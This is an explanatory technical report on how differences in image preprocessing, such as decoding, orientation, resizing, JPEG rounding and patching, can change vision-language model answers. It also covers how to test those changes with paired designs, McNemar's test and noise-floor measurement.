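# Testing whether vision-language systems stay reliable when image preprocessing changes

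## What happens to an image before the model sees it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text and produces text. People usually use one through a chat window, where they might attach a photograph of a till receipt and ask, "What is the total?" Companies use the same kind of model to extract data from forms, read charts and operate software from screenshots.

Before the model receives a photograph, other software preprocesses it by turning the file into pixels, setting the picture upright, converting its colours, resizing it and rewriting it as the numbers that the model takes as input. A developer trains and evaluates a model with one version of these steps. People who deploy the model often run a slightly different version, sometimes without knowing it, and the answers can change as a result. Testing reliability here means checking whether a system still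 gives the same answer to the same question about the same photograph when the preprocessing changes.

Most current VLMs have three parts, according to *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of six VLMs. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them with the user's words and writes the answer. A few newer models, such as NEO1.5, replace the separate encoder with a small embedding module. Preprocessing happens before all of this, and developers usually publish the code for it with the model. For example, PaliGemma's "processor" combines the image software of SigLIP, a vision model, with the text software of the language model Llama, according to *Processors*, a manual page from Hugging Face, a company whose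 website hosts many openly published models.

### From the file to upright pixels

Suppose the receipt photograph comes from an iPhone held upright, measures 3,024 by 4,032 pixels, and reaches a website as a JPEG file. The image may first change at the website's upload form, because many forms shrink or recompress pictures to save bandwidth. Anthropic warns in *Vision*, its guide to sending images to the Claude models, that lossy compression can leave artefacts that hurt the model's performance, especially after several passes.

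The next step is decoding. A JPEG file holds compressed frequency data, from which a decoder computes the pixels. *SysNoise* (2023), a paper by researchers at SenseTime, Yale and Beihang University, found that three common libraries (OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg) produce different pixels from the same file, although in principle there is one correct result. This is partly because some libraries use a faster and less exact version of the calculation. Whoever writes the application or the serving software (the program that runs the model and answers requests) chooses the library, often by keeping the default. The operating system can also affect the pixels. According to OpenCV's manual, the macOS image loaders that OpenCV can call return different pixel values because of Apple's built-in colour management.

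A photograph's pixels may be stored sideways. An iPhone saves every photograph in the landscape orientation of its sensor, however the user holds the phone. For an upright shot, it adds an orientation flag to the file's EXIF metadata (data recorded by the camera). Apple's developer documentation explains that software can read this flag and turn the picture 90° clockwise for display. Photo viewers do this, so the user never notices, but other programs vary. In MMCV, an open-source computer-vision library, two of the available decoders apply the flag by default and two always ignore it, so a programmer who switches decoders for speed can turn every portrait photograph sideways.

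The orientation flag can also be lost before the image reaches the provider. Pillow, the usual Python library for images, drops it by default when a program opens a photograph and saves it again. The programmer alexwlchan ran into this problem and suggests either rotating the pixels before saving or copying the metadata into the new file. A provider may correct orientation on its own servers, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* mentions in passing, but a correction that relies on the flag will not work if the upload form has already removed it.

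Decoding can change an image's colours. A decoded pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, and most models take them in that order. OpenCV returns them as blue, green, red, according to its *Image file reading and writing* page. If the developer's code doesn't swap them, an orange in the image turns blue. Some hardware decoders instead output one number for brightness and two for colour, and converting these back to red, green and blue does not quite reproduce the pixels from a direct decoder, according to *SysNoise*.

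Our JPEG has no transparent areas, but a PNG screenshot or logo might. The preprocessing code then has to place the image over a solid background before the model can take it, and the programmer chooses the background colour. Black text in a transparent image is readable over white but invisible over black.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The picture is still far too large for most models. Yang and colleagues describe three common ways to bring it down to size:

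- Fixed resolution: the software resizes every image to one preset size. Gemma4-E2B and SmolVLM2-500M work this way on square images.
- Dynamic resolution: the software roughly keeps the picture's proportions and lets its size vary within a budget, so a larger photograph yields more input to the model. Qwen3.5-2B does this.
- Tiling: the software picks a grid to suit the picture's size and shape, resizes the picture to that grid and cuts it into tiles of one fixed size, sometimes adding a small thumbnail of the whole. InternVL3.5-1B does this.

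The model's developer makes this choice, and the provider enforces it for hosted models. Amazon's Nova models, for instance, use whichever aspect ratio on a fixed list is closest to the image's own, according to AWS. Anthropic keeps the proportions and shrinks the image until it fits the model's limits. For its standard-resolution models, Anthropic's published rule shrinks our receipt to 952 by 1,269 pixels, about a tenth of the pixels the phone recorded.

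Once the new dimensions are set, resampling software computes each new pixel from the old ones using an interpolation rule. The simplest rule copies the nearest old pixel; bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest; bicubic and Lanczos use more. *SysNoise* tested eleven variants from two libraries and points out that two packages can give different results even when both call their rule "bilinear". Shrinking an image without smoothing it first can also cause aliasing (false patterns or lost detail), which the next section explains.

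The resizing rule can change even if nobody edits the application's code. A few older models, including Idefics3 and SmolVLM, are designed for Lanczos. Hugging Face's preprocessing software can resize images with either of two libraries, one of which is torchvision. Its manual page, *Image processors*, notes that older versions of torchvision substitute bicubic for Lanczos. Hugging Face therefore defaults to the other library where one of those versions is installed. But a developer who explicitly selects torchvision, perhaps because it is much faster, overrides that default and gets bicubic.

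Many pipelines then crop or pad the image. In *MLModelScope*, a platform for repeatable model evaluation, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) describe preprocessing for the image classifier Inception-v3, which keeps the central 87.5% of the picture and resizes that to 299 by 299 pixels. This crop is harmless for a dog in the middle of a lawn, but it can cut off the total near the bottom edge of a receipt. Padding preserves the whole picture but adds pixels that carry no information. The font classifier in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) uses black bars to make each image square, while Anthropic adds a thin strip to the right and bottom edges.

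The next step is normalisation. The software takes the decoded pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, divides them by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, with separate constants for each colour. The font classifier uses the customary constants from the ImageNet photograph collection, which for red are a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. A red value of 128 becomes 128/255 = 0.502, and then (0.502 − 0.485)/0.229 = 0.074. If the serving software skips the subtraction and the second division, the model receives 0.502 instead of the 0.074 it would have received in training, and the same kind of error affects the entire image. The error can't be seen by looking at the photograph. The model's developer sets these constants, and anyone else who runs the model needs only to copy them correctly.

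Last, the software divides the image into small squares called patches, which the model turns into vectors. Claude's patches measure 28 × 28 pixels, and each counts as one visual token, the unit in which a language model takes in an image. The number of tokens is ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 1000 × 1000 image, 1000/28 rounds up to 36, so the image needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens, and padding extends it to 1008 × 1008 so that the patches fit exactly. An image 1,009 pixels wide would need another column of patches. Some open models use patches 14 pixels across and merge each 2 × 2 block into one token, so each token also covers 28 × 28 pixels.

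The patch grid starts at a corner of the image regardless of what the image shows, so where a patch boundary falls on a printed 8 depends on every earlier resize, crop and pad.

### The reference pipeline

Preprocessing involves many choices, so this report judges correctness against the reference pipeline, which is the preprocessing and settings the model's developer used to evaluate the model. Any departure from that pipeline is non-standard preprocessing.

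Models usually keep the preprocessing from their training because changing it risks accuracy, as Yang and colleagues note. The developer measured the published scores with the reference pipeline, so they no longer cover a system once someone changes that pipeline, even if the new pipeline is better.

Non-standard preprocessing can also be deliberate. *Input-Adaptive Visual Preprocessing for Efficient Fast Vision-Language Model Inference* (2025) proposes adding a preprocessing stage before FastVLM, an existing model, to save computation. This stage crops out areas without content and chooses a resolution for each image, without changing the model's parameters. The paper calls the method compatible with other VLMs, such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, because it produces ordinary image data that they can accept. Compatibility in this sense doesn't establish whether their answers stay the same.

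The obvious place to look up an openly published model's reference pipeline is the configuration file that comes with it, which Hugging Face calls preprocessor_config.json. It records the image size, normalisation constants and similar settings, but it does not control everything that happens to the image file. In Hugging Face's example, the user's code opens the picture with Pillow and converts it to RGB before the published preprocessing starts, and nothing applies the orientation flag. Two teams can therefore load the same configuration file and still feed the model different images.

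For this reason, Dakkak and colleagues went further and gave each model on their platform a text file that lists the steps in order, including the colour order, crop, resize method and constants, and names the software versions. The font-classification project took the simpler precaution of routing every use of the model, whether live service or batch test, through one shared preprocessing function. Customers of a hosted model cannot fully do either, because part of the pipeline runs on the provider's servers and they can learn about that part only from documentation and experiments.

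### Three ways an image can change

If a departure from the reference pipeline changes an answer, whether that counts against the system depends on what happened to the image. There are three cases to distinguish.

Resizing an image can remove information needed to answer a question about it. A digit 20 pixels tall on the original receipt is about 6 pixels tall after the resize to 952 by 1,269, and if the print was faint, a 3 and an 8 may become indistinguishable. Anthropic says in a tutorial on reading charts that no prompt will recover a label that is too small at the resolution the model receives. The tutorial's remedy is a tool that crops the region from the full-size original and enlarges it. The company reports that this more than doubled accuracy on a public chart-reading benchmark. This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product, but the size of the gain suggests that much of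 the missing detail was in the original files.

Some preprocessing changes alter the numbers the model receives, although the image looks the same to a person. The cause can be a different decoder, a different interpolation rule or a slightly different colour conversion. Wrong normalisation constants can also cause this, since they don't affect the photograph on the user's screen. These changes are hard to catch because most answers are still right. Dakkak and colleagues use the term "silent errors" for discrepancies that leave most inputs correct but spoil a small number.

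*The model receives an image that shows something different from what the person saw.* Examples include the sideways receipt, the orange that turned blue, and a PNG whose hidden elements become visible after a careless conversion. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) reports both this conversion fault and ignored orientation flags in the serving program vLLM.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise how a picture has been rotated, by asking them to pick the angle from four options. On the 300-image version, GPT-4o recognised upright photographs 99% of the time. It was right on 69% of those turned 90° counter-clockwise, which is how an upright iPhone photograph looks when software ignores the orientation flag, and on 19% of those turned 90° clockwise. Its average on sideways pictures was therefore 44%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from knowing that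 a picture was sideways and guessing the direction. Newer systems of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably tell the two directions apart either, whereas human evaluators averaged above 97% on every rotation. The experiment covers only models from 2025 and before, and naming a picture's angle is a different task from reading a sideways receipt, but the results give little reason to rely on a model to correct for orientation errors in preprocessing.

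When preprocessing changes an image's pixel values but the picture looks the same, a changed answer is a failure of reliability, because everything a person would use to answer the question is still there. A wrong answer is also a failure of the system when preprocessing changes what the picture shows, though the model may not be at fault. If the orange in a photo comes out blue, for example, the model may describe the blue orange accurately, but the user asked about an orange one.

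Preprocessing can also remove information the model needs. If nobody could read the total from the shrunken image, a changed answer may be right, particularly if the new answer is that the figure is illegible. Requiring the old answer would reward a lucky guess.

Testers still have to measure the loss, for three reasons. First, the user sees the sharp original and doesn't know that the model received a blurred version, so a wrong total is just as harmful whatever its cause. Second, systems respond differently to missing detail. One says that it cannot read a figure, while another makes one up, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality or very small images. Third, testers can't interpret a changed answer without knowing how much information the transformation removed. Shrinking an image removes detail and also changes the numbers that encode it, so unless someone checks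 whether a person can still answer from the smaller version, testers will blame the model for some losses that no model could have avoided.

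## Why a small change in pixels can change an answer

Several steps between the file and the answer can greatly amplify a small difference in pixel values between two versions of the receipt photograph. Shrinking and JPEG compression do this before the model runs. Inside the model, the patch grid and the language model's token-by-token generation can do it too.

### Shrinking without smoothing

Suppose the receipt has a shaded box made of vertical black lines, each one pixel wide, with three white pixels between neighbouring lines. An upload form shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height using bilinear interpolation, without smoothing it first. Each new pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block of old pixels, but its value depends only on the four nearest the block's centre.

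If we number the columns of a block from 1 to 4, the rule averages columns 2 and 3. When the black lines fall in column 1 or 4, the box comes out white, with every pixel at 255. When they fall in column 2 or 3, each new pixel averages one black column with one white column, so the box becomes a uniform grey of about 128. Moving the camera just enough to shift the image by one pixel can therefore turn the whole box from white to grey. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which uses only one column, makes the box either solid white or solid black.

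Averaging all 16 pixels gives (0 + 255 + 255 + 255)/4, or about 191, wherever the lines fall. The individual lines still disappear, but the box keeps its true average shade.

Under the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, samples represent a pattern correctly only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the pattern. The unsmoothed shrink violates this condition. A fourfold shrink leaves one sample for every four original pixels, so the finest pattern the small image can hold repeats every eight original pixels. Our lines repeat every four, so unless the software blurs them away first, they turn into a false pattern or a false shade. This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards.

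The more an image is shrunk, the more it has to be blurred. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared common image libraries in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* and found that Pillow widens its filter to match the shrink factor, while the default functions in OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow used a filter of fixed width. When they shrank a drawing of a circle eightfold, the fixed-width functions left severe artefacts. They also shrank photographs and enlarged them again to see how much of the original survived. At a 64-fold reduction, the fixed-width method did little better than keeping one pixel in 64 along each side. They note that, in the worst case, an attacker can hide a completely different picture in a large image so that it appears only after a badly filtered resize.

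These were the defaults in 2021. A programmer can often turn smoothing on with a single argument, so aliasing is easy to fix. It is also easy to reintroduce, because you can't tell from a call to "bilinear" resizing whether the function smooths the image.

The interpolation rule affects pixel values even where there is no aliasing. Suppose four pixels in a row have the values 100, 100, 200 and 200, and a new pixel falls a quarter of the way from the second to the third. Nearest neighbour gives 100 and bilinear gives 125. A common bicubic formula, which uses all four pixels here and 16 in two dimensions, gives 120.

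Libraries also differ in which old pixel they treat as "nearest" when a new pixel falls exactly between two. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) built a 6 × 6 test image to exaggerate this effect and shrank it to 3 × 3 with the nearest-neighbour rule. Pillow's result was entirely black and OpenCV's was entirely white. They note that the differences on real photographs are much less obvious.

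### Rounding in JPEG files

A JPEG encoder separates the picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and uses the discrete cosine transform to convert each block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The transform itself loses almost no information, but the encoder then discards some by dividing each coefficient by a preset step and rounding to the nearest whole number.

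With a quantization step of 16, a coefficient of 7 becomes 7/16 = 0.44, which rounds to 0, and a coefficient of 9 becomes 9/16 = 0.56, which rounds to 1. The decoder multiplies these by 16 to get 0 and 16, so two coefficients that differed by 2 now differ by 16.

The decoding formula that Wang and colleagues set out shows what this does to the pixels. For a pattern that varies in both directions, the coefficient F adds the following to the pixel in column m and row n:

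F × ¼ × cos[(2m + 1)kπ/16] × cos[(2n + 1)lπ/16]

Here k and l set how finely the pattern varies across and down. Neither cosine can exceed 1, so the gap of 2 changes any pixel by at most half a brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255. The gap of 16 changes pixels by up to almost 4 levels, in a wave pattern across the whole block. A different resize that changes a dozen of the block's pixels by one level each can move a coefficient from 7 to 9, and the next JPEG save will then enlarge the difference.

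Rounding can also remove differences. With the same step, coefficients of 9 and 23 both become 16. A second save can therefore bring two versions of a photograph closer together or push them further apart, depending on where their coefficients fall between the rounding thresholds. Faint detail, such as a pale decimal point on a receipt, is particularly at risk of being lost because its coefficients are often small enough to round to zero.

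The blocks start at the top left corner of the image. If an upload form crops three pixels from the left and saves the picture again, every digit falls differently across the blocks, and the encoder rounds a different set of coefficients.

Most JPEG files also store colour at lower resolution than brightness, often with one colour sample for each 2 × 2 square of pixels. In the channel that records redness, pure red is about 255 and white is 128. If a red line one pixel wide runs down a white page, the encoder averages the line's column with the white column beside it, and both decode to about 192. The line's colour spreads over two pixels at half strength, while its brightness stays sharp. This hardly affects black text, but it might affect a thin red minus sign. Some hardware decoders also output images with reduced colour resolution. The NV12 format that *SysNoise* describes uses 12 bits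 per pixel, compared with 24 for ordinary red, green and blue values.

### Subsampling inside the network

Researchers first studied sensitivity to small image shifts in convolutional networks, the dominant image models before patch-based ones. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image and records the response at each position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the responses should move with it. Adding up the responses at the end should then give the same total, so the network should be shift-invariant, meaning that a shift does not change its output.

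Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks on 1,000 photographs each and found that moving or resizing the picture by one pixel could change the top prediction as much as 30% of the time. They attribute this to subsampling, in which networks save computation by, for example, keeping only every second response, usually without smoothing first. This repeats the shaded-box problem at several depths inside the model.

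*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how shifting a signal by one place can change the output of max-pooling, a common operation that here takes the larger value from each successive pair. Pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, with the last value moved to the front, pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The output's total doubles from 2 to 4, although the signal has the same repeating pattern.

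A shift by two places would have avoided this problem because the pairs would have stayed together. In general, invariance is exact only for shifts that are multiples of the subsampling factor, and the factors multiply as the network gets deeper. In one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor was 60, so they expected exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Zhang's remedy is to blur the responses before discarding any. In the toy example, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The two lists still differ, but both add up to 3. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the strongest blur raised the share of shifted pairs with matching predictions by 2.1 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy. Using a network with twice as many layers raised the share by only 0.6 points.

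Azulay and Weiss accept the logic but think blurring is only a partial remedy, because a network's nonlinear steps can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, blurring and subsampling a single dot gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the dot's position. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. When they tested Zhang's smoothed networks on small pictures placed in a black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time.

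Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Developers routinely train networks on randomly shifted crops to teach them to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss found that this works for photographs that resemble the training set, where the main object is usually large and central. For unusual photographs, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction up to about 30% of the time, even though the test used the same kind of cropping as the training. I expect a photograph of a crumpled receipt at the edge of a dark table to be closer to the unusual group than a portrait of a terrier is.

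Another approach is to choose the grid based on the picture's content. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), the network selects which responses to keep based on their values, so the selection moves with the picture. This gives invariance without blur, though the tests used circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. But when a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves on one side and a new strip enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this in *Lost in Translation* by sliding a crop across a slightly larger photograph. A one-pixel slide could still change the output for about 11% of images in a network whose design guarantees consistency under circular shifts.

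### What carries over to patches

Most VLMs use a newer kind of encoder, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches. This step is a form of subsampling, because the encoder applies its first set of weights only once every 14 pixels (for a typical patch size).

A single row of pixels can be split into patches four pixels wide, with the pixels in each patch multiplied by weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then added. A dot of brightness 9 in the third position gives the first patch a value of 27 and the next patch 0. If the dot moves one pixel to the right, the first patch's value becomes 36. If it moves one more, it enters the next patch, and the values become 0 and 9.

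Shifting an image sideways by two pixels changes the contents of every patch except those in blank areas. Each 14-pixel-wide patch loses two columns of pixels and gains two from its neighbour, and the encoder applies different weights to the remaining twelve because they have moved within the patch. A shift of exactly 14 pixels would move each patch's contents intact into the next patch, but the encoder would still attach different position information to them.

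The analogy with convolutional networks is limited because max-pooling discards values, whereas many encoders can keep all the information in a patch. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels in three colours contains 588 numbers, and these encoders turn them into a vector of a thousand or more. The information about a digit can therefore survive a shift in a different arrangement. Whether the model treats both arrangements as the same digit depends on its training, and the evidence from convolutional networks suggests that it may not do so for images unlike those in its training set.

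Large-scale training has stabilized labels more than the underlying vectors. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two vision models trained on very large image collections, using 1,000 photographs. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of them. But a VLM passes on the encoder's vectors rather than a label, so their second test is more relevant. They used each photograph's vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same kind of object, then checked whether a shift changed the match. At least one single-pixel shift changed it for about 38% of photographs with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP.

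That test is strict because a trivial change in the vector can swap two candidates that are almost equally similar. The figures therefore don't mean that 40% of the vectors changed in a way that would matter to a language model.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed scoring rule picks one crop from the image, and because the score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, a slightly shifted photograph usually yields the same crop. This cut the share of images that a one-pixel shift could affect to about 5% and lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point. The method suits photographs of single objects, but on a receipt it might crop out the total.

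### An extra column of tokens

Some models resize each side of an image to a multiple of the patch size, which adds another threshold. VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, a manual page for a training framework, explains that each side must be a multiple of 28 in models whose merged tokens cover 28 × 28 pixels, such as Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL. The resizing function in the Alibaba Wan Team's *qwen vl utils*, a copy of Qwen's image code, divides each side by 28, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by 28.

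An image 993 pixels wide gives 993/28 = 35.46, which rounds to 35, so the function shrinks it to 980 pixels. An image 995 pixels wide gives 35.54, which rounds to 36, so the function stretches it to 1,008. If both are 980 pixels tall, the first becomes 35 × 35 = 1,225 visual tokens and the second 36 × 35 = 1,260. A letter 900 pixels from the left edge also moves, to about 888 pixels in the first image and 912 in the second, almost a token's width apart.

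Rewriting the function in another language can change how it rounds exact halves. Python rounds them to the nearest even number, so a width of 1,022 pixels, or 36.5 tokens, becomes 36 tokens (1,008 pixels). A language that rounds halves up gives 37 tokens (1,036 pixels). The results differ for only one width in 56, so a quick test could miss the problem.

The function uses a different rule for images above a pixel limit. It scales the picture down to fit, then rounds each side down to a whole number of tokens. Suppose an operator sets the limit at 1,280 tokens' worth of pixels to save money. Our 3,024 by 4,032 receipt scales to 30.98 tokens across, which rounds down to 30. If the photograph were four pixels wider, it would scale to just over 31 and get an extra column, giving 1,271 tokens instead of 1,230.

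MaxText, a library for training and running language models, uses the same rounding rule in its code for the later Qwen3-Omni. Models with a fixed input size don't have this threshold, because every image produces the same number of tokens.

### From changed numbers to a changed answer

The language model writes its answer in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far. With random sampling turned off, the software picks the most probable token.

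Suppose the model is asked for the receipt's total, and it gives "The" a probability of 0.46 and "I" a probability of 0.44 as the first token. "The" would lead to "The total is £18.60" and "I" to "I can't read the total." A slightly different resize changes the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.46. The model now starts with "I" instead, and the rest of the answer changes because each token depends on the ones before it.

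A small change in pixels is more likely to alter a long answer than a short one, because more tokens could change. If each token in a 200-token answer had a 0.1% chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Many such changes affect only the wording. A misread digit early in a calculation is more serious, because the model uses it in later steps.

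The risk is confined to near-tied answers only if changes in preprocessing have a small effect on an answer's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability and 0 is an even tie. An answer with a probability of 0.52 has log-odds of 0.08, and one with 0.95 has 2.94. If a change in preprocessing can move the log-odds by at most 0.5, it can flip the first answer but can only lower the second to a probability of 0.92.

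A change too small for a person to notice can still be large in pixel values, so it may move the log-odds by more than a little. If a vertical black pen stroke two pixels wide shifts sideways by two pixels on a white background, two columns of pixels go from 0 to 255 and two others go from 255 to 0, the largest change possible for those pixels.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked a version of Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, but after a circular shift of two pixels it answered no. They had turned random sampling off, so chance in choosing tokens doesn't explain the flip. An extra column of tokens doesn't explain it either, because a circular shift leaves the image the same size. They then plotted the probability of the answer at other offsets and report that it made large jumps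 rather than just hovering around 0.5.

One picture, chosen as an illustration, is enough to refute the claim that only near-tied answers flip, but it can't show how common confident flips are. The same paper also has evidence for a weaker claim, that less confident answers are more likely to flip. Across many questions, the correlation between the model's confidence and whether its answer stayed the same when the image changed was 0.76, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.76² = 0.42). An operator who sends low-confidence answers to a person for checking would probably catch many of the unstable ones but miss some.

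Older experiments also count against the strict version. To check whether near-ties caused the changed predictions, Azulay and Weiss measured how much the top prediction's probability moved. For one copy of ResNet-50 tested on small pictures in a black frame, a one-pixel shift changed 29% of predictions. The probability moved by 0.093 on average across all images, including those whose prediction stayed the same.

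None of this theory predicts how often a deployed system's answers will change. The sampling theorem can identify a resize that will alias, and arithmetic can find the widths at which a token column appears, but the effect on the answer depends on the weights the model learned in training. Azulay and Weiss tested two copies of ResNet-50 from different software packages. The theory applies equally to both because they have the same architecture, but shifting a crop by one pixel changed the prediction 6% of the time in one copy and 14% in the other.

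## How to measure whether behaviour has changed

To measure how often answers change, testers ask a model the same question about the same image twice, once with the reference pipeline and once with the preprocessing under test, and compare the answers. Statisticians call this a paired design. Each image with its question is one item, and a test needs hundreds or thousands of items.

Only the preprocessing should differ between the two runs, so the model version, prompt, answer length limit and decoding settings (which control how the software picks each token) should stay the same. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) recommends also fixing JPEG quality, input resolution and the numerical precision of the model's arithmetic, so a tester studying one of these should hold the others constant. With a hosted model, it helps to send the two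 kinds of request in random order. If every original goes out on Monday and every resized copy on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night will look like an effect of resizing.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because some items are harder than others. If each pipeline received a different set of 1,000 receipts, one set might contain more crumpled ones. In a paired test, both pipelines get the same crumpled receipts.

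### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 items with known right answers and wants to know whether a new resizing library is safe. The model gets 800 right with the reference pipeline and 795 with the new library. The items divide as follows:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 35 | 165 |

Of the 165 items that were wrong both times, 15 changed from one wrong answer to another.

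If b is the number of items that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and N the total, then:

Accuracy difference = (c − b)/N = (35 − 40)/1,000 = −0.5 percentage points

The answer-change rate also counts the 15 items that swapped wrong answers:

Answer-change rate = (40 + 35 + 15)/1,000 = 9%

The accuracy difference is equivalent to five receipts, but 90 answers changed. Most of the changes cancel out in the accuracy figure.

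To find out whether the new library makes the model worse on balance, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the 75 items that went from right to wrong or the reverse. If the library makes no difference to accuracy overall, each of these is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

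(b − c)²/(b + c) = (40 − 35)²/75 = 25/75 = 0.33

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so there is no evidence of a net loss. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities, which is safer when few items flip, gives a p-value of about 0.64, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 64% of the time. If the split had been 50 to 25, the statistic would have been 625/75 = 8.3 and the p-value below 0.01, with the same answer-change rate of 9%.

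Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of a Llama model on about 25,000 questions. In one version, 8.7% of the scores flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy barely changed. In another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which was highly significant under their test. They conclude that a test for degradation should rely on the direction of the flips, because the number of flips was nearly the same in both versions.

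That is correct if the operator cares only about average quality. But in our example, the system now misreads 40 receipts that it used to read correctly, and the 35 improvements don't help the customers who sent those 40. An operator who has promised repeatable results also needs the answer-change rate. A tester can measure this rate without knowing the right answers, so it can be measured on customers' own images.

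### Failing to find a loss

McNemar's test doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy from the new library. The standard error of the accuracy difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N, which is 0.87 points here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.2. With two separate sets of 1,000 receipts, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the interval twice as wide.

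Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, warns against treating "not significantly different" as "equivalent". To claim equivalence, testers first choose the largest difference they would accept on either side of zero, then check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within those limits. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a robotics paper, applies the method to the same kind of four-cell table.

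The 90% interval in our example, −1.9 to +0.9 points, fits within a margin of 2 points but not 1, so a tester who chose the margin after seeing the results could get whichever verdict they wanted. The tester would need about 6,400 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, assuming the true difference is zero and scores flip at the same rate.

### The noise floor

Some of the 90 answers might have changed even if the tester had run the reference pipeline both times. The noise floor is the rate at which answers change between repeated runs on identical input.

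Setting a model's temperature to zero turns off random sampling, but the model's probabilities can still vary slightly between runs, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

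Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may split up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model outputs.

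The company sent one text prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant calculations with versions that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the server took about 60% longer with the new calculations, even after some optimisation (42 seconds instead of 26).

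Operators who run their own models can choose to accept that tradeoff. Doing so makes the comparison cleaner, because identical pixels will give the same answer every time, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive. A tiny change in the pixels can still flip a nearly tied answer.

Published noise floors vary widely. When Kübler and colleagues reran an identical command at temperature zero, 1.3% of scores flipped. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites self-disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0% for two OpenAI models from 2023. These figures are for text. For a vision-language system, *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro whose accuracy differed by up to 7 points, or three of the 43 videos. It adds that reasoning models sample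 their intermediate reasoning even at temperature zero, which is another cause of variation. Given this spread, a tester should measure the noise floor on the system and items under test instead of borrowing a figure.

Suppose about 30 answers (3%) change when the tester reruns the reference pipeline, and 90 change with the new library. The difference, 6%, can understate how many items the library affects, because noise and preprocessing can affect the same items. For example, the model might read a smudged digit as 3 half the time and 8 half the time. If the new library makes it read 8 every time, its answer will differ from the first run's answer half the time, exactly as it would on a rerun. The library has changed the model's behaviour on this item, but the excess over the noise floor doesn't include it.

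The 3% figure also doesn't show which of the 90 changes are noise. To find out, the tester can run those items ten more times under each pipeline and compare only the new answers, since the original runs were used to select the items.

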